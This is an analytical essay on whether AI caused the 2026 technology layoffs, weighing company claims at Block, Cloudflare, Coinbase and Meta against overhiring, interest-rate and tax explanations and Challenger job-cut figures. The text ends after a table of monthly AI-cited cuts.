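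Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, reaches a similar conclusion from outside the industry. Inskeep (2026), in *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI is…*, interviewed him for the American radio network NPR about his view that AI won't lead to mass layoffs. Kapoor is making a forecast, which goes further than Hoffman's "as yet". If AI replaced most call-centre workers in 2027, that would count against Kapoor's forecast, while Hoffman could say he had expected it.

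### What Hoffman stands to gain

Hoffman has a lot of money and effort invested in AI. When he spoke in June, he was an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public. He was on the board of Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, and would stay until the end of the year. He planned to spend more time on Manas AI, a drug discovery company he had co-founded.

He had also co-founded Inflection AI. In 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired most of its 70 employees in a deal reportedly worth $650 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Reid Hoffman*. He had helped set up OpenAI and joined its board, but told Fortune (2023) that he had come to see potential conflicts with start-ups.

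Hoffman's investments give him a motive to play down AI's part in layoffs, because voters who blame AI may demand laws that make those investments less valuable. But he also has a motive to emphasize it. Many businesses buy AI in the hope of spending less on staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic are worth more if investors believe AI can replace workers. I don't know which motive is stronger, and Hoffman may not know either.

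Hoffman's politics are also relevant when he blames tariffs for the weak job market, because he is a prominent critic of the Trump administration, which imposed them. On 29 May he published an essay titled *Trump is investigating me to keep me quiet*. He made the tariff argument on his own podcast in February, and in June he repeated his point about global turbulence to el Kaliouby, who runs an investment fund he has put money into. Neither host asked him for names or figures.

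None of this refutes him. Readers can assess his argument that executives look stronger when they blame AI without knowing anything about his shares. I would give little weight to his report that industry contacts had seen "no evidence", because listeners have to trust him about whom he asked and what they said. The overhiring explanation doesn't require the same trust, since many companies publish their headcounts and anyone can check how fast they grew.

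## The case that AI is behind the cuts

In the podcast of 11 February, Hoffman said his contacts saw no evidence yet of AI replacing workers. Fifteen days later, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that he was cutting nearly half of his staff because AI let a smaller team do more. Coinbase and Cloudflare gave similar explanations in May. All three companies claim that AI saves labour. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, explained Meta's cuts as a way to free money for AI.

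### Block

Block owns Square, which handles card payments for small businesses, and the payment app Cash App. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Jack Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, announcing that he would cut the company's staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. The business was growing, with gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) up 24% on a year earlier.

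Dorsey's letter has no figure for how much work the tools save. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) includes some from Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief. For about 18 months, employees had been using goose, an AI agent that Block built on language models, to draft emails and automate routine work. Ahuja said that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that a model for judging lending risk, which had once taken a full quarter to build, now took a fraction of that time.

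Even if the 40% figure is right, it is too small to explain all of Block's cut. When each person produces 1.4 times as much, a company needs 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of its old staff to produce the same amount. If all 10,000 employees, not only the engineers, became that much more productive, about 2,900 jobs would be unnecessary, but Block cut more than 4,000.

Dorsey seems to have expected AI to make up at least part of the difference later. In his note to employees, reported by HODL FM (2026), he rejected cutting gradually "as this shift plays out". Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term. The cut was partly labour-saving and partly anticipatory, in the terms used for LinkedIn.

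Block might have cut some of the jobs anyway. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of Block's workforce was at risk in annual performance reviews. That is as many as 1,000 people. However, Block's managers may already have had AI in mind when they planned those reviews.

When critics said that Block was just correcting its overhiring, Ahuja replied, "Look at the data." Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Ahuja expected about $2 million in 2026.

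The first part of this reply is fair, because gross profit per employee should have fallen if Block had hired thousands of people with nothing useful to do. But the jump to $2 million comes mostly from the cut. Block was forecasting gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, which is $2 million each for 6,000 people and $1.2 million each for 10,000. Any company that dismisses 40% of its staff and keeps its customers can report a similar jump, whatever its reason for the cut. Goose also can't have contributed much to the rise in 2024, because employees began using it around September of that year. Block had cut about 1,000 jobs that January.

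### What happened at Block afterwards

Block almost immediately rehired a few of the 4,000 people it had laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported about four rehires by 19 March, including one person laid off because of what Block's leadership called a "clerical error". That is too few to suggest that Dorsey had misjudged what AI could do.

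By August, Dorsey was telling other companies to copy him. He said Block was shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Block wrote in its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that in June AI agents "helped write and review nearly all of our production code changes". This is good evidence that AI had become part of almost all programming at Block, but "helped" could mean anything from making a small correction to writing the whole change.

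Block's business kept growing at about the same rate as before the cut:

| Quarter | Growth in gross profit on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025, before the cut | 24% |
| January–March 2026 | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | 25% |
| July–September 2026 | 22% |

In the third quarter Block also spent $636 million on product development, 11% less than a year earlier. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes the lower spending and higher gross profit as a sign that AI and automation are doing the work of the departed staff.

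24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) instead attributes almost all of the rise in Block's operating profit to Cash App's loans, which grew 40% to $19 billion. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also mentions steady consumer spending. A lender with a working app can lend more for several quarters without many new features, so a shortage of engineers would take time to show up in its profits.

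The results do show that Block could manage without 4,000 people for at least two full quarters. Either AI was doing their work, or much of it had not been needed. Elon Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff in 2022, before AI agents could do much programming, and the site kept running. To tell the two explanations apart, you would have to know what the 4,000 people had been doing and who or what did that work in the summer.

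In February Dorsey had defended making one large cut, arguing that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. Block cut jobs again on 4 November, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which cites a Business Insider report. Block did not say how many jobs it cut. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a group that produces training and other content. Managers told employees that the company was "using better tools to handle routine tasks".

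The managers did not mention AI, but this small round fits the labour-saving explanation better than the February round does. They named a kind of work that software plausibly does well and described tools that Block was already using. If Dorsey had cut far too deeply in February, he would more likely have been hiring by November. But Block had also cut staff in January 2024 and March 2025, so habit may partly explain a further round.

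### Cloudflare's "measurers"

Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, cut more than 1,100 jobs in May, about 20% of its workforce. In an email to staff, made public as *Building for the future*, co-founders Prince and Zatlyn wrote that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months, and that employees in engineering, human resources, finance and marketing were running thousands of AI agent sessions a day.

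Growth of 600% means seven times as much use. It doesn't measure how much work the AI finished, because an employee who repeats a request after a bad answer also raises the total.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was more specific about which work AI had taken over. In a Wall Street Journal article, he called most of the people he had dismissed "measurers", meaning middle managers and staff in finance, law, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding in which period a sale counts as revenue). He argued that AI could now measure an organisation more precisely than the best employees could. He had kept the "builders", such as engineers, and the "sellers", and had a record number of open positions, according to *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026).

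AI's abilities alone can't explain this choice. Angelo cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory do most tasks in finance, law and management, as well as most tasks of engineers and sales representatives. If Prince had dismissed the people whose tasks AI could do, many engineers would have lost their jobs too.

Whether AI leads to job cuts probably also depends on how much work a company wants done. Cloudflare can sell more if its engineers build twice as many features, but it doesn't need the same accounts audited twice, so faster auditors soon run out of work. Labour savings from AI are therefore most believable as the reason for cuts in work like auditing. They are less believable as the reason for cuts to Srinivasan's product teams at LinkedIn, which are more like Cloudflare's engineers.

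Prince and Zatlyn said the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise". They gave departing employees full base pay until the end of 2026, so Cloudflare would save little on salaries before 2027. After that the savings could be large, unless the company hires as many people for its open positions as it dismissed. If it does, AI will have changed which jobs exist at Cloudflare without reducing their number.

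MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's third-quarter revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly four years, because of demand for AI security products. Half a year of good sales can't show whether AI is doing the measurers' work well, because measurers such as internal auditors find mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden for years.

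### Coinbase and the crypto slump

Coinbase is the weakest of the three cases because its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave AI as only one of two reasons for the cuts. "Two forces are converging at the same time," he wrote in a 5 May post quoted in Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026). The two were AI and a weak crypto market, which meant that the company had to reduce its costs. According to Lokmat Times' *Coinbase to cut about 14% of workforce*, Armstrong said he had watched engineers use AI "to ship in days what used to take a team ...", and that employees outside the technical teams were now releasing working code.

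Armstrong planned to organise staff into "AI-native pods". In an ordinary software team, a product manager decides what to build, a designer draws it and engineers write the code, and all of them spend time explaining things to one another. In the smallest pods, one person would do all three jobs by directing AI agents. Armstrong would also get rid of managers who only manage. Each manager would be a "player-coach" who did some of the team's work and had up to 15 direct reports. The company would have no more than five layers below its two top executives.

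A company can cut many jobs by having each manager supervise more people. A company of 5,000 people, roughly Coinbase's size before the cut, needs about 700 managers if each has seven direct reports, but only about 330 if each has fifteen. Seven is an assumption, and Coinbase may not reach fifteen everywhere, but flattening could account for up to half of the 700 or so jobs it cut. Fortune (2026) described the flatter structure as the main motive. As at LinkedIn, such flattening doesn't require AI.

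The slump could explain the rest. Bitcoin had lost more than a third of its value since October, and analysts expected Coinbase's first-quarter revenue to fall 26%, with trading volumes down 48%, according to cryptoevents.global (2026). If revenue falls 26% and staff 14%, the company still has more employees per dollar of revenue than before.

Coinbase had also made large cuts without AI during the previous crypto slump, when it cut 18% of its staff in June 2022 and another 950 jobs in January 2023. A cut of about 14% would therefore have been quite likely in 2026 even if AI had made no progress. Armstrong's pods may better explain how he planned to run the company after the cut than why he made it. The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026), from a crypto news site unrelated to Dorsey's company, reported that about 680 people were affected.

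### Do companies cut more when AI works well?

Around 80% of companies using AI had reduced their headcount, according to a Gartner survey of 350 companies with revenues above $1 billion, reported by The Times of India. The survey found that companies with strong returns from AI had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with weak or negative returns. If AI's savings were driving layoffs, the companies that get the most from AI should be cutting the most jobs.

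The survey counts against Dorsey's claim that other companies are merely late to the same discovery, because many of the companies surveyed had cut jobs without first finding that AI worked for them.

Defenders of the labour-saving explanation have two good replies. A company where AI works well may grow faster and keep its people, as Prince kept his engineers, so strong returns can accompany few layoffs. And a company with weak returns so far may have cut staff because it expected better ones. In the second case AI is still a cause, but the company cut jobs in anticipation of savings it had not yet made. The survey is stronger evidence against the idea that AI already does the work of most people who lose their jobs than against a single company's claim. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, finds such company claims most credible at large technology firms whose work is easy to automate.

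### Better agents and bigger forecasts

AI also improved a great deal while people argued about these cuts. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so what Hoffman's contacts told him in February may have been out of date by the autumn.

Task length matters because people have to assign and check each task. If an agent can manage only ten-minute tasks, an engineer must divide a day's work into about fifty pieces and check each one. An agent that can manage day-long tasks would let her assign several in the morning and review them in the afternoon, which is roughly what Armstrong's one-person teams would need.

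How much labour an AI agent saves depends on how often it fails. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to do a task by hand, or one hour to describe it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails a quarter of the time and she then does the task herself, her average is 1 + 0.25 × 8, or three hours. If it fails half the time, the average is five hours. She is 2.7 times as productive in the first case and 1.6 times in the second, even if the agent's successful work is equally impressive in both.

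Dorsey based his February cut partly on what he expected AI to do, and AI's progress in the autumn does not change that. If agents can now do the work of most of the people he dismissed, his forecast was good. A sceptic who judges layoffs planned in 2027 by what AI could do in early 2026 will probably underestimate how many of them happen because AI can do the work.

The best-known forecast of white-collar job losses comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He repeated the warning about half of entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Even counted from May 2025, the five years don't end until 2030, so the 2026 layoffs can't confirm or refute the forecast.

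Amodei's forecast could come true without layoffs, because entry-level jobs also disappear when companies promote their junior employees and don't hire graduates to replace them. Much of the effect he predicts would therefore not show up in layoffs like those at LinkedIn or Block.

Dorsey's forecast is easier to check. In his February letter, he expected the majority of companies to reach the same conclusion "within the next year" and make "similar structural changes". If that means cutting about 40% of staff, LinkedIn's 5% cut in May was far smaller. The forecast may be right by February 2027 if any reorganisation around AI counts, but readers could then infer little from it about jobs.

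### Do job cuts pay for data centres?

The second version of the case is that companies are cutting jobs to help pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend a combined total of about $725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn becomes the latest name on a 100,000-job tech layoff list* (2026). Almost all of it was for AI infrastructure. Meanwhile, all four were looking for savings elsewhere, and some were cutting thousands of jobs.

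Zuckerberg told Meta's employees on 30 April that capital spending was behind the company's upcoming job cuts. Meta was about to lay off some 8,000 of its 78,865 employees and planned more cuts for the second half of the year.

In January, Meta told investors that it planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, with a midpoint of $125 billion. How much of that those 8,000 jobs could pay for depends on the cost of each employee, including shares, benefits and office space, which can only be guessed. Block expected its February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or a little over $200,000 per job, and Meta probably pays more.

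| Assumed yearly cost of each employee | Yearly saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of $125 billion | Equivalent in days of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1.6 billion | 1.3% | 5 |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.6% | 9 |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.8% | 14 |

Meta could not finance its data centres by dismissing people. Even if it dismissed every employee, it would save only about $32 billion a year at $400,000 each, roughly a quarter of the bill. Zuckerberg therefore can't have meant that the 8,000 salaries would cover the spending.

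The spending could still have influenced the cuts. The cost of data centres, like that of LinkedIn's servers, reduces profit gradually. If everything lasted five years, $125 billion of spending would reduce profit by $25 billion a year, and a saving of $3.2 billion would offset 13% of that. An executive who has promised investors a certain profit might well find that worthwhile, and would probably look for the rest in advertising revenue, cheaper suppliers and slower hiring.

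A sceptic could point out that Meta could have kept all 8,000 people by building 2.6% less. Since it chose not to, Zuckerberg must have thought these jobs were worth less to Meta than the last few data centres. Perhaps they were worth less than they cost, in which case Meta should have cut them even without an AI boom.

The reply is that AI raises the return that every other expense has to earn. Imagine a team that costs Meta $10 million a year and brings in $11 million. Meta would normally keep it because it earns more than it costs. But if Zuckerberg believes that $10 million of AI chips will bring in $15 million, and he has set a limit on total spending, he cuts the team to pay for the chips. AI has not done any of the team's work, and hiring the team was not a mistake. Meta would have kept the team without the AI spending, so this is a funding cut under the counterfactual test.

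The reply holds only if the company's resources are limited. A company with no limit on spending would keep the team and buy the chips, because both are profitable. Meta has access to a great deal of money, but managers' time, electricity and investors' patience are all limited, and Zuckerberg told employees that he was making a trade-off. He had some reason to say so, since employees might find it less insulting than hearing that software can replace them. But telling people that they are losing their jobs to pay for chips also makes the company look bad.

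The funding explanation fits Amazon less well. Amazon had cut roughly 30,000 jobs since October 2025 and was one of the four big spenders, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he was removing layers of management that had built up between 2020 and 2022. Rising capital spending and falling headcount at the same company don't prove that one caused the other. The evidence would be stronger if, among companies with similar hiring histories, those whose AI spending had grown fastest relative to their profits had also cut the most jobs.

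Cisco, which makes networking equipment, cut about 4,000 jobs alongside record revenue, so a general collapse in sales was not the reason. It also sells equipment to the companies building data centres, so the AI boom brings it money as well as costs. If Cisco used the savings to develop and sell more AI equipment, the job cuts were, in a sense, made to fund AI. They would also look much like the way companies have always moved spending towards products that sell better.

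The funding explanation fits Meta better than Block or Coinbase, which aren't building data centres on a similar scale. LinkedIn is in between, since its managers complained about infrastructure costs but later held its computing capacity steady. Even where AI spending explains why a company wants to save money, it doesn't explain which people have to leave. Managers who need to save $3 billion will presumably start with the teams they would miss least, which may well be the ones they hired too quickly in 2021.

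## Whether pandemic hiring explains cuts made in 2026

Hoffman's main alternative explanation to AI is pandemic overhiring, and there was a hiring boom during the pandemic. Amazon grew from 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 1,608,000 two years later (Richter, 2026, *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose*). Many workers quit in those years, so Amazon must have hired far more than the 810,000 people it added.

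Layoffs followed soon after the pandemic hiring. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, and Amazon announced about 18,000 cuts in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Chatbots can't have replaced the workers Meta laid off, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. Overhiring explains these cuts well. It is a less obvious explanation for layoffs in 2026, when companies had already had more than three years to correct it.

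### Headcounts since 2019

| Company | 2019 | Peak | Latest | Revenue in latest quarter | Yearly revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,608,000 (2021) | 1,576,000 (end of 2025) | $200.6 billion, up 20% | $0.5 million |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 228,000 (2025) | 223,000 (June 2026) | $90.0 billion, up 18% | $1.6 million |
| Alphabet | about 119,000 | about 190,000 (2022) | about 190,000 (end of 2025) | $127.6 billion, up 25% | $2.7 million |
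| Meta | 44,942 | 86,482 (2022) | 66,775 (September 2026) | $64.6 billion, up 26% | $3.9 million |

Microsoft counts its staff at the end of June, while the other companies' 2019 figures are for December. Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2026) lists Meta's year-end headcounts, and Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported its latest headcount. The Alphabet headcounts are estimates that combine Richter's growth figures with the 181,269 employees FXStreet (2024) reported for autumn 2024. Revenue is for April to June at Amazon (2026) and Microsoft (2026), and for July to September at Meta and Alphabet. Alphabet's revenue comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The last column is four times the quarter's revenue divided by the latest headcount.

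Only Meta has reversed much of its expansion. It added about 41,500 people between 2019 and 2022, and now has 19,700 fewer than at its peak. The other three companies are within about 2% of their peak headcounts.

The Washington Post similarly found in May that Amazon, Google and Meta together employed roughly as many people as at their 2022 peak, The Times of India reported. But Amazon accounts for about 85% of that total, and most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery. If everyone at Meta left, the total would fall by only about 4%. The finding is therefore weak evidence about software engineers.

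AInauten's *Silicon Valley is slashing jobs. Don't blame AI* (2026), a summary of the Post's article, attributes the layoffs more to overhiring, interest rates and investors' expectations than to AI. A flat headcount is odd evidence for overhiring, though, because companies that had been correcting that mistake since 2022 would presumably employ fewer people by now.

### Did the surplus ever go away?

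The companies may never have removed their pandemic-era surplus, perhaps because they dismissed people in one department while hiring in another. That would leave them with plenty of jobs to cut in 2026. Comments by Amazon's Andy Jassy somewhat support this explanation. Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. When Amazon cut about 14,000 jobs in October 2025, Jassy said the decision was "not even really AI-driven — not right now, at least", and blamed the company's culture.

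Companies that overhired during the pandemic may since have grown enough to need the extra staff. By mid-2026, Alphabet (2026) had reported 12 consecutive quarters of double-digit revenue growth, so its revenue was at least a third higher than three years earlier (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). Suppose a company had 120 people doing 100 people's work in 2023. If the work grew as fast as revenue, the company would now have enough work for 133 people and be short-staffed. But work often grows more slowly than revenue. Google, for example, can charge more for an advertisement without hiring anyone. If the work grew only a third as fast as revenue, there would be enough for 111 people, and nine of the 20 surplus employees would still be surplus.

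Meta is the best test of these explanations. It had cut its staff to 67,317 by the end of 2023, then added more than 11,500 people over the next two years. In May 2026 it laid off about 8,000. A company with thousands of idle employees left over from 2021 would probably not have added 11,500 more, unless it needed different skills. So either Meta overhired again in 2024 and 2025, after the period Hoffman named, or it needed those people at the time and later decided it didn't.

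Matthew Martin, an economist at the research firm Oxford Economics, suggests that technology companies may be replacing some workers with people who have other skills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *It might feel like layoffs are soaring. They’re not* (2026). In that case, AI would be changing whom these companies employ more than how many people they employ. Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 1,800 layoffs in July 2024 along with plans to hire 1,800 people to speed up its work on AI, as Richter recounts. Google had removed 35% of the managers who oversaw small teams by August 2025, and Alphabet's total headcount rose that year.

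Companies could settle much of this from their own records:

- **Start dates.** If the surplus dates from the pandemic, most of the people a company dismissed in 2026 should have joined before 2024, in the departments that grew fastest.
- **Vacancies.** A company that had too many people will leave the posts empty. One that wanted other skills will hire under new job titles, and one that cut too deeply will soon advertise the old jobs again.
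- **Workload.** Suppose a support team answered 1,000 questions per person each month in 2019 but only 600 in 2022. If the figure was still 600 in early 2026, the surplus had never gone away.

WARN notices don't give start dates, so they can't settle the question.

### LinkedIn's earlier layoffs

LinkedIn's headcount is harder to trace, because Microsoft's annual report breaks down employees by function, not by business. In May 2025, LinkedIn's website listed 18,400 to 18,500 full-time employees, according to Verdict. A year later LinkedIn had just over 17,500, so its staff had shrunk by about 5% before the 2026 cuts. Revenue grew by 12% over roughly the same period, so revenue per employee rose by about 18%, or 15% excluding exchange-rate effects.

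| Announced | Jobs worldwide | Jobs in California notices | Reasons LinkedIn gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 716 | 187 | Fluctuating demand and a retreat from China |
| October 2023 | about 668 | 396 | Agility, accountability and fewer layers |
| May 2025 | no total given | 281 | None |
| May 2026 | about 875, unconfirmed | 606 | Profit, agile teams and infrastructure |

The California figures for 2023 come from WARN Firehose's *LinkedIn Layoffs*. That site lists each notice twice, so its total of 1,910 is too high. The 396 jobs appear in notices dated December 2023, which are presumably part of the October round.

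LinkedIn's October 2023 layoff memos, which WRAL TechWire published in full, read much like those of 2026. Management called such changes a "necessary and regular part of managing our business", close to the "regular business planning" of 2026. Research and development managers wanted "improved efficiency & transparency through reduced layering". They cut 563 jobs, of which 137 were engineering managers, 38 were product staff and 388 were other engineering roles, and planned to open a small number of new roles. LinkedIn wanted fewer layers before AI agents could write much software, so the fact that it wanted the same in 2026 is weak evidence that AI was the reason for the cuts.

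LinkedIn gave no reason for the layoffs in its May 2025 notices. Those laid off included software engineers and machine-learning specialists. A month earlier, Satya Nadella had said that AI wrote up to 30% of Microsoft's code. Verdict noted his statement but found no confirmed link with the layoffs.

The size of the layoff rounds counts against overhiring as the explanation. Layoffs should get smaller as a company sheds its surplus staff, but in California, LinkedIn's 2026 cut was the largest of the four rounds and more than twice the size of the one a year before.

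If all 875 jobs cut in May 2026 were surplus, LinkedIn needed about 16,600 people. If it had needed the same number a year earlier, it had about 1,800 too many then, a tenth of its staff, even after two rounds of layoffs in 2023 had removed nearly 1,400 jobs. If LinkedIn was growing and needed slightly more people each year, the surplus in 2025 must have been larger.

Executives sometimes tolerate that much waste, and Andreessen would say they tolerate far more. But a surplus is the number of people a company has minus the number it needs. LinkedIn could have had 875 people too many in 2026 because it hired them in 2021, or because new tools, cancelled products or a higher profit target had since reduced the number it needed. Headcounts alone don't show which of these was the cause.

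### Interest rates, taxes and slower growth

Companies may also cut jobs because rising interest rates make capital more expensive. The Malaysian outlet Business Today (2022) argued during the first wave of layoffs that this had forced technology companies to adjust. A product that will earn $100 ten years from now is worth $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, but only $56 at 6%. The team building it may therefore be worth funding at 2% but not at 6%, even if its work hasn't changed. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024, higher rates had led many companies to shift their focus from revenue growth to profit.

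US interest rates rose mainly in 2022 and 2023, so they explain the layoffs of those years better than a new round in 2026. They can matter again when a company starts to borrow. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $58.7 billion at the end of 2025. According to Meta's second-quarter results (2026), it owed $83.7 billion by June. Its free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) had fallen from $14.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Higher interest rates make that debt more expensive, but Meta's AI spending is a large part of why it needs the money.

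A change in US tax law also made engineers more expensive for a few years. From 2022, companies had to deduct domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of all at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have made no profit. But it could deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year, so it would have owed 21% tax on $900,000 of taxable income, or $189,000. The burden eased in later years as companies deducted the rest.

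This could have contributed to layoffs between 2022 and 2024, especially at small companies without much cash. But in July 2025, ten months before LinkedIn's cuts, a new law made American engineers cheaper by restoring the immediate deduction (Alphabet, 2025). Meta expected to pay much less federal tax as a result (CFO Dive, 2025). The law also let companies deduct the cost of eligible equipment faster, so they had no clear tax reason to prefer people to data centres.

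A company can end up with too many employees even while sales are rising, if sales grow more slowly than it expected. If a company with 100 employees hires 20 more for 20% growth and gets 10%, it has 120 people for 110 people's work. This doesn't fit the four large companies in 2026, when their revenue was growing by 18% to 26%. Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the third quarter, but that was largely because of losses on its investments, and its operating income rose 30%. Meta was under pressure from costs, as its expenses rose 68%, or about 36% without a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement, while revenue rose 26%. Slower growth is a more plausible explanation at LinkedIn, where revenue was growing at about half Microsoft's rate, but its managers would have had to expect much faster growth than they got.

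### What Oxford Economics found

The best-known support for Hoffman's suspicion is Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (7 January 2026), which concluded that companies didn't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

Its economists used two kinds of evidence, according to *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The first was data from the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas on the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 US cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. For comparison, between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in an ordinary month.

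The economists then looked at productivity. If machines were doing the work of many people, output per remaining worker should have been growing faster, and in general it wasn't.

This is good evidence that AI was not causing mass unemployment in 2025, but much weaker evidence about any particular layoff. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 55,000 is about 0.03% of them. Even if AI had taken over every one of those jobs, national productivity would have risen by only about 0.03%. That is far too small a change to notice, so the productivity test can't show whether the AI explanations for those layoffs were true.

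*Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the economists thought the 55,000 figure was more likely too high than too low, for much the same reason as Hoffman. On overhiring, they wrote only that they "suspect" some firms present their layoffs in a flattering way. The Challenger counts can't confirm this because they rely on what employers say. The figures also stop in November 2025, before the cuts at Block, Meta and LinkedIn.

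### Why 2026?

A surplus from 2021 shrinks as people leave. Suppose a company has 120 employees but needs only 100, and a tenth of them quit or retire each year. If it doesn't replace them, it has 108 after one year and 97 after two, so the surplus is gone without layoffs. Yet Amazon, Meta and five other technology giants kept their combined payrolls roughly level from 2022 to 2025, according to *The tech jobs bust is real. Don’t blame AI (yet)* (2026), an article in The Economist. To do that, they had to keep hiring. Executives who thought they had far too many people would probably have stopped filling vacancies before laying anyone off.

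That reasoning is less persuasive where the surplus is in management layers. When a manager leaves, the team still needs someone to report to, so the company appoints another. A structure from 2021 can therefore long outlast most of the people who first filled it. This is the most convincing link between pandemic hiring and layoffs in 2026, and it fits Amazon's corporate offices and LinkedIn's repeated attempts to remove layers.

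Pandemic hiring still doesn't explain why so many companies cut jobs at the same time. Layoffs in the US information sector, which covers media and technology companies, have been rising since December 2025, according to a Yale Budget Lab analysis that The Irish Times (2026) cites. Nothing about hiring in 2021 would make layoffs start rising four years later. By Andreessen's account, AI became good enough to do some of these jobs in that same month. But the Yale researchers could not link the rise directly to AI, and companies often announce cuts around the turn of the year.

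Overhiring explains the timing of cuts well in 2022 and 2023 but poorly in 2026. It may still explain which teams a company chooses to shrink. If LinkedIn had too many layers in October 2023 and still had too many in May 2026, something else must explain why it made its largest Californian cut in 2026. The reason could be the rising server costs its managers complained about, the tools they expected to speed up their teams, or other companies' layoffs, which might have made its own less likely to draw criticism.

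## Whether a company's stated reason can be trusted

Headcounts and financial accounts rarely show why a company cut jobs, so the best-known figures on AI and layoffs come from employers' own explanations. Hoffman thinks those explanations overstate AI's role. In March, Sam Altman made the same complaint about almost every company. He had been more careful a month earlier, when he said he didn't know "what the exact percentage is" and that there was also "some real displacement by AI", as Angelo (2026) reported in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*.

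### What Challenger counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm: employers pay it to help the people they dismiss find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the employer's stated reason, which it doesn't check.

An announced job cut can be a person losing a job, a vacancy that the employer will no longer fill, or a hiring plan that it has withdrawn, according to CME Group, an exchange operator that summarises the figures for traders. The cut may happen at once, later or never.

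In April, the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles" (CME Group, 2026). The firm's AI total therefore seems to combine jobs cut to pay for AI with jobs cut because AI can do the work or is expected to.

Layoffs.fyi, which counted 103,000 layoffs by mid-May, tracks layoffs for any reason at technology companies, including those outside the United States. Articles about AI often quote its total, but it can't show how many of those layoffs AI caused.

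Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which draws on Challenger's full report. From January to November, they cited AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 cuts they announced, or 21%. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694 cuts, or 5%.

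Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts by the end of November, 16% more than a year earlier, while cuts across all industries fell by 41%. This contrast makes technology look more unusual than it was, because much of the overall fall came from the US government. Its announced cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, which implies almost 300,000 the year before. Without government, the overall fall is about 23%. Government cuts don't explain the growth in AI's share, because leaving them out raises the 2025 share only from 5% to 6%.

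### How two companies can make a month

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June–September | 175,440 | 32,422 | 18% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

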